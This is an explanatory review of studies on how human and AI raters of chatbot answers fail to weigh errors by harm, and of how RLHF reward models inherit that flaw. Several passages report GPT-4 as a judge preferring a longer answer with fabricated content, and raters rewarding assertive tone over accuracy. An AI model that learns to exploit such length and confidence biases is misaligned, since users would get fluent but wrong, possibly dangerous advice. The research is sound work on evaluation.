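# Human raters' insensitivity to the severity of factual and reasoning errors in AI answers

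## How ratings become a training signal, and what severity means

Raters are people who read an AI language model's answers and judge how good they are. Companies that build chatbots train their models on large numbers of these judgements, so whatever raters habitually overlook can end up in the finished product's behaviour. Crowd raters are recruited online and have no special knowledge of the subject, while expert raters have training or subject knowledge. Raters do two main kinds of work. In a pairwise comparison, they read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In an overall rating, they give an answer a single score for general quality, with no separate score for accuracy.

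Neither form has raters judge how much damage an error would do. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a fever medicine to give a small child. A correct answer gives the dose, 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and names the guideline behind it with its year of publication. Two faulty copies of this answer each change one detail. The first gets the guideline's year wrong by two, and the second gives a dose of 150 milligrams per kilogram. A parent who relies on the first copy loses nothing, but one who relies on the second may poison the child. Whether raters judge the two copies differently, and by how much, is an empirical question. It matters because the model is trained on those judgements.

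### From a choice to a reward

The standard way to train on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the usual process. A language model already trained on a large body of text produces candidate answers to a prompt, and people compare the answers in pairs. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is used in place of the raters because people could not judge every answer produced during training.

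Developers usually build the reward model out of a language model, changing its output from text to a single number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects those numbers to the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the correct answer about the fever medicine scores 2 and the wrong-dose answer scores 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives about 0.73, which means the reward model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will choose the correct answer. In training, developers start from the raters' choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable. The fitted gap would be about 1 if 73 raters in 100 chose the correct answer, and about 2.9 if 95 did.

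Only the gap between two scores affects the predicted preference, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73 percent as any other pair one point apart. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy and not as an absolute measure of quality. A single choice records which answer won but not why, so a rater who rejected an answer over a lethal dose leaves the same record as one who rejected it over a date. The reward model can learn severity only if raters reject answers with dangerous errors more often than answers with harmless ones. Few pairs go to a hundred raters in practice, so it has to learn this pattern from many single choices on different prompts. If raters prefer the correct answer over the wrong-year answer 73 times in 100, and equally often over the wrong-dose answer, both gaps are 1 and the reward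 model penalizes the two errors equally.

The last stage trains the language model on those reward scores. In the objective given in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), the model maximizes its expected reward minus a penalty that grows as its answers drift from those of a reference model. Training therefore favours whatever raises the score by more than it adds to the penalty. This doesn't make RLHF bad for accuracy overall. *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on machine translation, credits the method with making the output of large language models more helpful, truthful and harmless. Preference labels also don't all come from people. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists AI feedback and task verifiers, which are programs that check an answer automatically, as other sources. A verifier can check a sum, but it is harder to write one for a paragraph of advice to a parent, so people,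 or models imitating their judgement, still do much of the checking there.

### Three separate failures

Suppose raters give the wrong-year answer and the wrong-dose answer the same score. This could happen for several reasons, which writers on the subject often fail to distinguish. One is a failure of detection, where the rater doesn't notice the error. Another is the weight given to a noticed error, meaning how far it lowers the rating. A rater may recognise that the dose is wrong but deduct very little because the answer is clear and friendly. Or the rater may take errors seriously but deduct the same amount for every error, regardless of severity. The invented scores below, out of ten, show the pattern each would produce.

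| What the rater does | Correct answer | Wrong year | Tenfold dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices both errors and weighs them by harm | 8 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Notices neither error | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Notices both, gives them little weight | 8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Notices both, gives them equal weight | 8 | 6 | 6 |

These failures have different remedies. Raters who miss errors need time, sources or expertise; raters who notice errors but don't lower their ratings need different instructions; and raters who deduct the same amount for every error need a way to express how bad an error is. Experiments can show more than one failure at once. *Style Over Substance* (2023) planted factual errors of varying severity in answers. Crowd raters did little fact-checking, while the language model GPT-4, acting as judge, sometimes detected major errors in an answer and still preferred it to a short correct one.

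Average ratings can hide whether raters missed a serious error or noticed it and penalized it too lightly. If half of all raters notice the wrong year and take off one point, while one in ten notices the wrong dose and takes off five, both answers lose half a point on average. It looks as if raters penalize both errors equally, but those who noticed an error weighed it sensibly, and the only problem is that raters missed errors. To tell the two failures apart, an experimenter has to ask raters which errors they noticed or point the errors out to them.

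A pairwise comparison between a correct answer and a copy with one error added mostly measures whether raters notice the error, rather than how much weight they give it. A rater who notices the error has a reason to pick the correct answer and no reason to pick the other. The comparison measures weight only when the faulty answer has some advantage, such as more detail or a better explanation, and the rater must decide how much of that advantage the error cancels.

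### Severity and blatancy

Severity here means how much harm an error would do to someone who relied on it. Blatancy is how easily a reader can see that a statement is false. The wrong dose is a severe error but not a blatant one, because it differs from the right dose by a single zero and a reader without medical knowledge has no reason to question it. If the other copy had dated the guideline to 2203, every reader would have noticed the mistake, but it would not have harmed any child.

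Experiments can easily confuse an error's severity with its blatancy, because the simplest way to create a "major" error is to write something absurd. If raters then mark the absurd answer down, they have shown that they can recognise and dislike an obvious falsehood, but not that they would mark down a subtle, dangerous one. A fair severity test compares ratings for answers that differ only in how serious their errors are, so it has to hold blatancy constant. The experimenter can do this by choosing errors that raters notice equally often, or by telling the raters where the errors are.

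### The bird survey

The idea behind such a test predates chatbots. Economists often estimate the monetary value of nature through contingent valuation, which surveys people on how much they would pay for something no market sells. If the method works, people should offer more for a larger amount of the same good. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) tested this with migrating waterfowl that die after landing in ponds of waste oil. Visitors to two shopping malls read that wire-net covers over the ponds would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, then wrote down the most they would pay. Each person saw only one of these numbers.

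The mean offers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, from groups of 288, 286 and 281 people. The median was $25 in all three groups. Exxon paid for the research after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when it faced claims for this kind of damage, so the result suited the company. But Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass.

The economist Richard Carson, a practitioner of the method, replied in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), which listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups did offer significantly different sums for different amounts of a good. Carson attributed the failures mostly to small samples, poor survey design and hurried settings such as shopping malls. Carson also noted that the bird survey's questionnaires described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and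 "about 2%" of the bird population, a detail that retellings tend to omit. Anyone who thought in shares of the population was therefore comparing one tiny benefit with another. Even so, Carson conceded that the bird survey should probably count as a case of insensitivity.

Later evidence falls between the two camps. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, cites a 2017 review in which 27 of 59 studies failed a between-group test of this kind, all of them about "non-use" values, the worth people attach to things they will never visit or use. Failure is therefore common but not inevitable. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, collected 13 explanations for it and argued that a failed statistical test does not by itself discredit a survey. In their own study of four sizes of oil spill in Arctic Norway, offers differed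 clearly only between the largest spill (1,869 kroner) and the smallest (1,086 kroner).

Passing the test may also mean less than it seems to. When Carson reanalysed a small repeat of the bird survey and left out the two highest offers, the mean offer rose with the number of birds, from $54 to $62 to $88. A hundredfold increase in birds had raised it by about two thirds. Economists disagree about how steep the rise should be, and Carson stressed that theory predicts its direction but not its size. Raters of a chatbot's answers could likewise penalise the tenfold dose more than the wrong year, but by much too small a margin.

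The bird survey stated the number of birds in its question, whereas a rater must first find the wrong dose. Scores in a severity test can therefore be flat because raters missed the error, an explanation the bird survey largely ruled out. The survey's percentages do have a close counterpart in rating. Even a careful rater who judges an answer by the share of its statements that are true will find one false statement in the wrong-year answer and one in the wrong-dose answer, and will score them alike.

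### One person or separate groups

Carson reports that respondents who value several levels of a good in a contingent valuation survey almost always offer different sums for different levels. Chung showed each participant two conservation programmes, one protecting 20 percent of the Amazon rainforest and one protecting 50 percent, and found that offers rose by nearly 6 percent for every 10 percent of additional area.

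Part of the explanation is that a number on its own is hard to judge. Few people know whether 20,000 is a lot of birds to lose, but anyone can tell that it is more than 2,000. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) reviewed many studies in which preferences changed depending on whether people judged options side by side or one at a time, and attributed the changes to how easily people can evaluate a feature in isolation. *When is more better* (2005) also lists separate evaluation among the causes of insensitivity to magnitude. In an earlier experiment by Hsee, people who each saw only one serving of ice cream valued a small portion in an overfilled cup more than a larger portion in an underfilled cup. A replication with 403 participants, reported in *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), again found that people judging one option at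 a time favoured the lesser one, but it found weaker support for the claim that they favour the greater one when they see both.

The difference is also partly statistical. People vary widely in what they will pay for anything, and Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, notes that comparing people with themselves removes that variation. In the bird survey, the standard deviations ran from $132 to $187. With groups of under 300, the difference between the smallest and largest programmes had to reach roughly $29 to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a real but modest sensitivity.

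Another, less flattering reason is that a person who sees both amounts can guess that the larger one is supposed to get the larger sum, and may go along with this to be consistent. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who first raised the charge of insensitivity in the 1980s, discounted within-person tests for this reason. Carson's answer was a survey about Mono Lake in California, which asked people to value three successive rises in the water level. They put a high value on the first two and very little on the third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers. They were evidently reading the details, not just offering more money for more water. The example shows that within-person answers can be thoughtful, but not how often they are.

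Comparing chatbot answers side by side mostly does not make the severity of errors easier to judge. The two answers in an ordinary pair differ in length, tone, structure and content, and a rater almost never sees the wrong-year and wrong-dose copies of one text together. The wrong dose appears beside some quite different answer, and the wrong year appears in another pair, often shown to another rater. In judging the size of an error, each rater is in the position of the mall visitor who read about 20,000 birds and no other number. A test between groups therefore comes closer to what ordinary preference data contain than a within-person test, which estimates what raters can do when they see the contrast directly.

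## Experiments that plant small and serious errors

Raters who produce ordinary preference data divide their attention between an answer's errors and its other qualities. Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji designed the experiment in *Style Over Substance* so that its raters would have to do the same. They took 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, from a set of 80 that researchers often use to compare chatbots. They left out mathematics and coding questions, which require expertise, and writing tasks, which are partly a matter of taste. GPT-4 then wrote twelve kinds of answer to each question, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had about three minor errors and one had about three major errors. The other two were factually correct but imitated English learners, one with spelling mistakes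 and one with bad grammar. GPT-4 did not always follow these instructions, so Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited them by hand where necessary.

The 12 kinds of answer form 66 pairs, and showing each pair in both orders for all 40 questions gave 5,280 comparisons. The 377 crowd raters who judged them came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. All were workers in the United States with more than 5,000 completed jobs and a success rate of at least 99 percent. They picked the better answer or declared a tie, and could not submit in the first 20 seconds. A panel of 20 experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons under the same instructions. The experts held master's degrees or higher from English-speaking countries and had attended two tutorials on the criteria. They were trained to judge text but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions.

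### From wins to scores

Wu and Aji summarised the verdicts with Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. If answers of kind A have the score $R_A$ and answers of kind B the score $R_B$, then A's expected result against B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0. Equal scores give an expected result of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. The curve has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry formula, on a different scale. Scores start at 1,000 and move after every comparison:

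$$R_A' = R_A + 32\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is the actual result. If both kinds of answer stand at 1,000, the winner rises by 16 points and the loser falls by 16. A favourite gains less from a win, because its expected result was already high. The final scores depend somewhat on the order of the comparisons, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders.

The table gives the scores for the 100-word answers and the win rates they imply for the correct answer, counting a tie as half a win. Each win rate is calculated from scores based on comparisons among all twelve kinds of answer, not only direct comparisons between the two kinds it describes.

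| Answer of about 100 words | Crowd score | Correct answer's win rate, crowd | Expert score | Correct answer's win rate, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | | 1162 | |
| One minor error | 1074 | 52% | 1137 | 54% |
| Several minor errors | 1032 | 58% | 1024 | 69% |
| Several major errors | 1025 | 59% | 892 | 83% |

The crowd raters responded to errors, and responded more strongly to several errors than to one, but they hardly distinguished minor errors from major ones. They would prefer an answer with several minor errors to one with several major errors 51 percent of the time, while experts would do so 68 percent of the time.

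The crowd's 7-point gap between minor and major errors could easily be due to chance. Each kind of answer took part in 880 crowd comparisons, and if those comparisons were independent, the standard error of a gap between two scores is roughly 16 points. The crowd may have no true preference, or it may prefer minor errors over major ones as much as 55 or 56 percent of the time, but a strong preference is hard to reconcile with the data. The expert scores are far less certain because each kind of answer took part in only about 33 expert comparisons, which puts the standard error near 75 points. The experts' 270-point gap between correct answers and major errors is still well beyond chance. Their 132-point gap between minor and major errors is suggestive at best, and among the 50-word answers it shrank to 41 points, a win rate of 56 percent. The crowd's gap for those shorter answers was 15 points,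 a win rate of 52 percent.

The major errors differ from the minor ones in obviousness as well as severity. GPT-4 received the same instructions for both, except that "minor" became "major". In the answers about stress, the minor errors include a recommendation to sleep for ten hours and an invented meditation teacher called John Zen. The major errors include ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", a supposed combination of flute-playing and yoga. Ten cups of coffee is worse advice than ten hours of sleep, but it is also much easier to recognise as wrong. The experts may therefore have penalised the major errors for being obvious, severe or both. This ambiguity is less of a problem for the crowd's result, because the crowd's verdicts barely changed even though the major errors were both more harmful and more obvious.

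### Length against truth

Length mattered more to the crowd than any of these errors. The crowd gave short correct answers a score of 970, 55 points below its score for long answers with several major errors. At those scores, the crowd would choose the long answer over the short correct one about 58 percent of the time, while the experts would choose the short correct answer 69 percent of the time. Across all comparisons, the longer answer won 57 percent of the time with the crowd and 52 percent with the experts.

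Two language models acting as judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1, favoured length more than either group of people did, at 68 and 67 percent. Unlike the human raters, GPT-4 also wrote out its reasons. In one case, the question was how to resolve conflicts at work, and the longer answer recommended the "Ollivander Method". GPT-4 wrote that the name comes from Harry Potter and that the advice was confusing, but it still preferred that answer to a shorter one with sound advice and imperfect English, because the longer one had more detail.

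The crowd raters may also have noticed the errors and forgiven them. Wu and Aji ran a second version of the task that bears on this, in which raters judged each pair separately for accuracy, helpfulness and language. If the crowd had noticed the errors but cared more about detail, its accuracy verdicts should have separated true answers from false ones much more sharply than its overall verdicts had. The accuracy scores were as follows.

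| Answer | Crowd, accuracy only | Experts, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1056 | 1180 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1030 | 963 |
| Correct, 50 words | 963 | 1040 |
| Several major errors, 50 words | 955 | 787 |

The crowd's scores moved closer together instead. The gap between the long correct answer and the long answer with major errors was 66 points in the overall verdicts but only 26 for accuracy. The crowd put the short correct answer and the short one with major errors 8 points apart, a win rate of 51 percent, while the experts put them 253 points apart, a win rate of 81 percent. Length affected even the crowd's accuracy verdicts, in which the long answer with major errors would beat the short correct one about 60 percent of the time.

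This suggests that the crowd raters' main failure was not detecting the errors. Raters who cannot tell which answer is false have to judge accuracy by something else, and a longer answer looks better informed. Asking them a separate question about accuracy is therefore of limited use, at least when they have no means of checking facts.

### Whether the crowd was paying attention

These raters' low agreement with the experts suggests that they may just have been careless. Cohen's kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Between the crowd and the experts it was only 0.08, about what random clicking would produce.

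But random clicking would also have left all twelve kinds of answer with roughly equal scores. The crowd put long correct answers 121 points above short correct ones, a win rate of 67 percent, so its raters were not all clicking at random. Raters can see length at a glance, so this gap alone doesn't prove that they read the text. The 66-point gap between correct answers and those with major errors is better evidence that some of them did.

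The kappa figure also looks worse than it is. The experts and GPT-4 had a kappa of only 0.09, although both gave lower scores to answers with more and worse errors. Verdicts on single pairs are noisy when many of the pairs, such as two flawed answers of different lengths, have no obvious winner. The crowd raters declared ties in only 9 percent of their comparisons, compared with 20 percent for the experts, so ties do not explain the crowd's near-even result for minor and major errors.

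We can roughly estimate how many raters noticed the errors by assuming that those who did picked the correct answer and the rest chose at random. The correct answer's win rate of 59 percent against major errors then implies that about 19 percent of the crowd noticed them, and its rate of 58 percent against several minor errors implies about 17 percent. For the experts, the same calculation gives 65 percent for the major errors and 38 percent for the minor ones, with a wide margin of error. The assumption is crude, since raters had other reasons to choose between two separately written answers, but the calculation shows that missed errors alone could account for the crowd's flat scores.

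### Fabrications that people notice

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, found a much clearer response to planted errors. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each: one true, one with a minor fabrication and one with a major fabrication. The 419 participants, from the online research platform Prolific, each read 18 answers to different questions, six of each type. They could like, dislike or share each answer, and then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5.

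| | True | Minor fabrication | Major fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy rating | 3.99 | 3.21 | 2.43 |
| Liked | 71% | 52% | 34% |
| Disliked | 10% | 28% | 48% |
| Shared | 15% | 12% | 11% |
| Correctly judged true or false | 72% | 29% | 53% |
| Unsure | 19% | 24% | 22% |

These results show that ordinary people do not ignore falsehood when they say what they like. An answer with a major fabrication received fewer than half as many likes as a true one, and likes closely followed accuracy ratings.

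Nahar and colleagues, however, told GPT-3.5 to make the minor fabrications subtle and the major ones substantial and noticeable. When the question is what colour the sun is when seen from space, the true answer is white, the minor fabrication is pale violet, and the major fabrication is neon green, with the added claim that space agencies guard the secret closely. In another set, Napoleon's height is five feet six and a half inches in the true answer, five feet four in the minor fabrication and seven feet two in the major one. The major fabrications are more absurd, but nobody would come to harm by believing either kind. The experiment varied blatancy and left severity roughly constant, so the fall in ratings from minor to major fabrications is weak evidence of how people would treat a dangerous error.

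The figures suggest that detection accounts for most of that fall. People misjudged about 8 percent of true answers as false. Compared with true answers, the share judged false was 20 points higher for minor fabrications and likes were 19 points lower. For major fabrications, the share judged false was 45 points higher and likes were 37 points lower. Likes therefore fell by a little under one for each additional fabrication that someone spotted. These are averages and can't show what any one person did, but they are consistent with major fabrications losing more likes because more people spotted them, rather than because those who did judged them more harshly.

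Even so, participants accepted major fabrications as true about a quarter of the time and minor ones nearly half the time. The conditions were favourable for spotting them, since all participants knew that a machine had written the texts and that some might contain fabrications, and they were asked about accuracy after every answer. The crowd raters in *Style Over Substance* only had to say which of two answers was better, so Nahar and colleagues came closer to measuring how well people can detect falsehoods when they are looking for them.

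Half of the participants also saw a warning beside each answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The warning lowered the mean accuracy rating from 3.29 to 3.13 for minor fabrications and from 2.56 to 2.30 for major ones, and left the rating of true answers unchanged at about 4. Dislikes of fabricated answers also rose, from 44 to 52 percent for the major ones. Likes of fabricated answers fell by a few points, too little to rule out chance. The warning therefore improved people's accuracy judgments without clearly reducing their approval of false answers, so training a reward model on likes may lose some of the benefit of warning raters.

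### One wrong date in a long answer

Models get a name, number or date wrong in an otherwise sound answer more often than they make an absurd claim. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested the more common kind of error. They asked GPT-4o mini for two answers, of five or eight sentences, to each of 100 factual prompts. They planted one to three false details in one answer of each pair, trying to leave the style unchanged, and corrected any obvious mistakes in the other. Three annotators then compared the pairs. They called 18 percent of them ties and chose the more accurate answer in 77 percent of the rest.

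If ties count as half a win, the figure is 72 percent, well above the 58 percent implied for the crowd in *Style Over Substance* when one of two long answers had several minor errors. The design may have helped raters, because both answers in a pair came from the same model and covered much the same material, so a planted error often contradicted the other answer. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer gives the tower nine storeys and the other eight. A rater who sees both knows that at least one is wrong and which fact to think about. Raters don't get this clue when the two answers cover different material.

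Findeis and colleagues did not vary how serious the errors were, so the 77 percent measures only detection. They also found that fact-checking made GPT-4o a better judge. It chose the more accurate answer 63 percent of the time with a simple instruction to pick the better text, and 81 percent of the time when a fact-checking tool with web search supplied evidence.

People miss factual errors often enough to affect how researchers design their studies. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that ask clarifying questions, used answers that broke one of the user's stated requirements instead of answers with false facts, partly because participants in a pilot had rarely detected the false facts. A reader can find a broken requirement by comparing the answer with the request, but to catch a false fact they have to know the correct one or look it up.

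### Errors in plain sight

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, made errors much easier to notice by using descriptions of pictures. Each description was in Chinese and contained one error, made by changing a single character. For a picture of a man in a yellow shirt playing tennis, the description might call the man a woman or a boy, call the shirt purple, or call it a coat. Twenty-five university students rated the quality of 64 such descriptions from 0 to 100, half of them beside the picture and half beside a correct description. Nobody had told the students that the descriptions contained errors.

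The students deducted different amounts for different errors. With the picture in view, the average score was about 25 for a wrong gender, 33 for a wrong colour and 53 for a wrong age or type of clothing. When the faulty description appeared beside a correct one, the averages were about 26 for gender, 38 for colour, 51 for age and 59 for clothing. This counts against the idea that raters naturally treat all errors alike, because it shows that people who can see an error plainly can judge how serious it is, even when they are rating only overall quality and the error is one character long.

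It is less clear what they were grading. None of these mistakes would hurt anyone, so the ranking can't have come from a judgement of harm. Sun and colleagues suggest that social norms made the gender errors seem serious, and that the brain processes colour differently from other properties of objects, but they tested neither explanation. The students also rated the gender and colour errors faster than the others, which may mean that those errors were more conspicuous and were rated as worse partly for that reason. The ranking is also unstable. In the 2020 experiment that Sun and colleagues adapted, crowd raters judged wrong colours most severely, followed by gender, clothing and age, and about half of the differences were too small to be reliable. Raters clearly consider some errors worse than others, but their judgements need not depend on the errors' consequences.

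In other experiments, the number of errors had a clearer effect than the kind of error. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants saw an AI tool make one, three or five errors and then bid money to use it. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce bids more than errors on hard ones, though they might seem more alarming. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, compared reactions to biased answers, hallucinations and factual errors. Participants' severity ratings did not differ reliably between the three, but their willingness to trust the chatbot next time did. Neither experiment varied harm directly.

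### Raising the stakes

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied how much harm an error would do, kept the errors equally obvious and collected ratings of the answers themselves. Warren, Eser and colleagues come closest in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). They showed each of 5,151 American users of AI chatbots a screenshot of one question and its answer. The question was about snake plant care, a simple physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, and the answer was right or wrong. The wrong plant answer recommended watering every day, the wrong physics answer multiplied instead of dividing, and the wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams twice a day instead of 100.

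Participants first judged the answers without help. They rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 out of 5 and of wrong ones 3.63, a small difference given that the wrong answers were wrong on the main point. They were more suspicious of medical answers, whether or not the answers were correct. Among the roughly 4,100 people whose screenshot carried some sign of the chatbot's confidence, Warren and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers depended on the topic. High stakes seem to have made people warier of the subject without making them better at finding the error. Training a reward model on such ratings would teach it to score medical answers a little lower in general rather than to penalize wrong doses.

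The next screen showed the correct answer and whether the chatbot had been right. Because everyone now knew about the error, their ratings reflected how much weight they gave it. Among the same 4,100 people, trust in the chatbot fell by an average of 1.42 points on a five-point scale when the answer was wrong. This drop did not differ reliably between topics. Trust did not fall clearly more when the error was a fivefold overdose than when it was bad advice about a houseplant, and the same held for people's overall impression of the chatbot. With so many participants, the study would probably have detected a difference of about a quarter of a point.

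This is the most direct sign so far that people may give errors similar weight regardless of harm, but the design leaves other explanations open. Each topic had only one question, so any peculiarity of the three wrong answers could have hidden an effect of the stakes. People trusted the medical answers less to begin with, which left less room for trust to fall. Both versions of the medical answer also ended by telling the reader to consult a healthcare professional, which may have made the overdose seem less dangerous. Finally, the experiment measured trust in the chatbot rather than ratings of its answers. Someone might reasonably consider a chatbot that fails at easy physics as unreliable as one that gets a dose wrong, and still think the wrong dose is a much worse answer.

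People may still be aware of the stakes despite this result. In a separate survey of 1,000 chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 79 percent said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health advice, compared with 59 percent for everyday needs such as recipes. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 25 people rank 1,500 questions by the consequences of getting them wrong, and these rankings correlated at 0.71 with language models' rankings of the same questions. Consequences were these participants' only criterion, whereas a rater choosing between two answers has to think of the consequences unprompted and then decide how much they should count against everything else in the text.

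## Experiments on confidence, fluency and marked falsehoods

Raters who cannot check a claim may judge it by how confident it sounds. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this by varying how confident and authoritative answers sounded and counting the errors that raters reported.

The researchers asked five language models to summarise a news article, write a product description or explain how to do something, and set the tone with a hidden instruction. In one version, the model had to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well. In another, it had to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two more versions called for simple or complex language, and a baseline version did not specify a tone. This produced 1,500 answers, about 300 per version, with no planted errors.

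Three separate groups of crowd raters from Prolific judged the answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another scored assertiveness and complexity, and the third marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. Raters in the third group were asked to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues then marked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were. The table compares the two sets of marks for factual errors and for inconsistencies, where an answer misrepresents material in the request. It leaves out refusals, which made up 24 percent of the hesitant answers and 3.5 percent of the baseline answers.

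| Tone of the answer | Factual error, crowd | Factual error, researchers | Inconsistency, crowd | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |

The crowd reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The crowd marked factual errors about two thirds less often in assertive answers than in hesitant ones, while the researchers marked them twice as often. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the hesitant answers contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language had no comparable effect on the crowd, which marked factual errors in 5.1 percent of simple answers and 4.4 percent of complex ones.

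The instruction to look facts up probably had little effect. Raters earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked, and median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour. At that rate, a rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, which left hardly any time to look facts up.

### Why a gap in rates is not a detection rate

It is tempting to divide 4.3 by 20.3 and conclude that raters notice about a fifth of all factual errors. But the crowd may have marked some answers that were correct, and the two rates don't reveal how often both groups marked the same answer. Let $e$ be the share of answers that contain an error, $d$ the share of those that raters mark, and $f$ the share of correct answers that raters mark by mistake. The total share of marked answers is then

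$$m = e\,d + (1 - e)\,f$$

The experiment gives $m$ and an estimate of $e$, but neither $d$ nor $f$. If raters never marked a correct answer, the detection rate $d$ would be 21 percent at baseline, 9 percent for assertive answers and 57 percent for hesitant ones. With any false alarms, the true rates would be lower. If raters wrongly marked just 5 percent of the correct hesitant answers, $d$ for hesitant answers would drop from 57 to 22 percent, about the same as the baseline maximum. A hesitant tone may therefore make raters more suspicious of true and false statements alike without helping them find the errors.

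There is some evidence that raters report factual errors that aren't there. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different request. The swap didn't change whether the answer's facts were true, and the instructions asked raters to judge facts regardless of the request, but raters still marked the swapped answers as factually wrong more often. Their poor opinion of the whole answer apparently affected their judgement of the facts.

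Any false alarms would put the detection rate for assertive answers below 9 percent. If the researchers' own marks are right, the crowd missed at least nine in ten of the assertive answers that contained a factual error.

That figure is for pooled verdicts, but individual raters may do better. Hosking and colleagues largely reused the procedure from their first experiment, in which four people marked each answer and the most common mark counted, with a tie counting as half. If each person independently had an 18 percent chance of noticing an error, the error would appear in the pooled verdict only about 9 percent of the time. Individual raters may therefore have noticed up to 18 percent of the errors in assertive answers and, by the same calculation, up to 30 percent of those in baseline answers. These individual rates matter more for training because reward models mostly learn from single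 judgements.

All of these estimates depend on the researchers' own marks, which are a weak standard. Hosking and colleagues concede that their marks are "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". They knew what they expected to find, and could often have guessed from an answer's tone which instruction had produced it. If they read the assertive answers more sceptically than the hesitant ones, they could have produced part of the pattern. They may also have counted small inaccuracies that an ordinary reader would let pass.

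The researchers' sample was also small. The published percentages match counts of 12 wrong answers out of 59 at baseline, 14 out of 57 for assertive answers and 6 out of 48 for hesitant ones, so the apparent doubling of the true error rate from hesitant to assertive answers could be chance. The evidence is stronger that the crowd reported far fewer errors than the researchers did in both baseline and assertive answers, and fewer in assertive answers than in hesitant ones. Every mark was a yes or no, so the data cannot show whether the missed errors were trivial or serious.

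The group that scored only overall quality also preferred confident answers. Its scores correlated with the assertiveness scores at 0.68, and it rated the hesitant answers worst. Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run in either direction, since good answers may sound more assured. The results from the hidden instructions are better evidence that tone itself raises ratings, but they aren't conclusive because the instructions also changed the content of the answers.

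### Fluent errors against curt truths

In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands combined fluent or curt language with correct or subtly false content in chatbot conversations about *The Lord of the Rings*. The participants had all passed a quiz on the subject. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, they rated the fluent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as the curt one that gave correct answers.

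The errors may still have lowered the ratings. Suppose a curt, correct chatbot scores 6 out of 10. If fluency adds one point and the errors subtract one, the fluent, incorrect chatbot also scores 6. The scores would also match if both effects were three points or zero, so equal ratings show only that the two effects offset each other.

The quiz makes ignorance a less likely explanation than it would be with ordinary crowd raters. But someone who knows the story well can still overlook a subtle mistake in a fluent paragraph, so the participants may have missed some of the errors.

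The evidence that style changes what people believe is clearer for longer explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Their estimates improved when the wording of an explanation reflected how confident the model was, so confident language does not have to mislead if models use it only when they are likely to be right.

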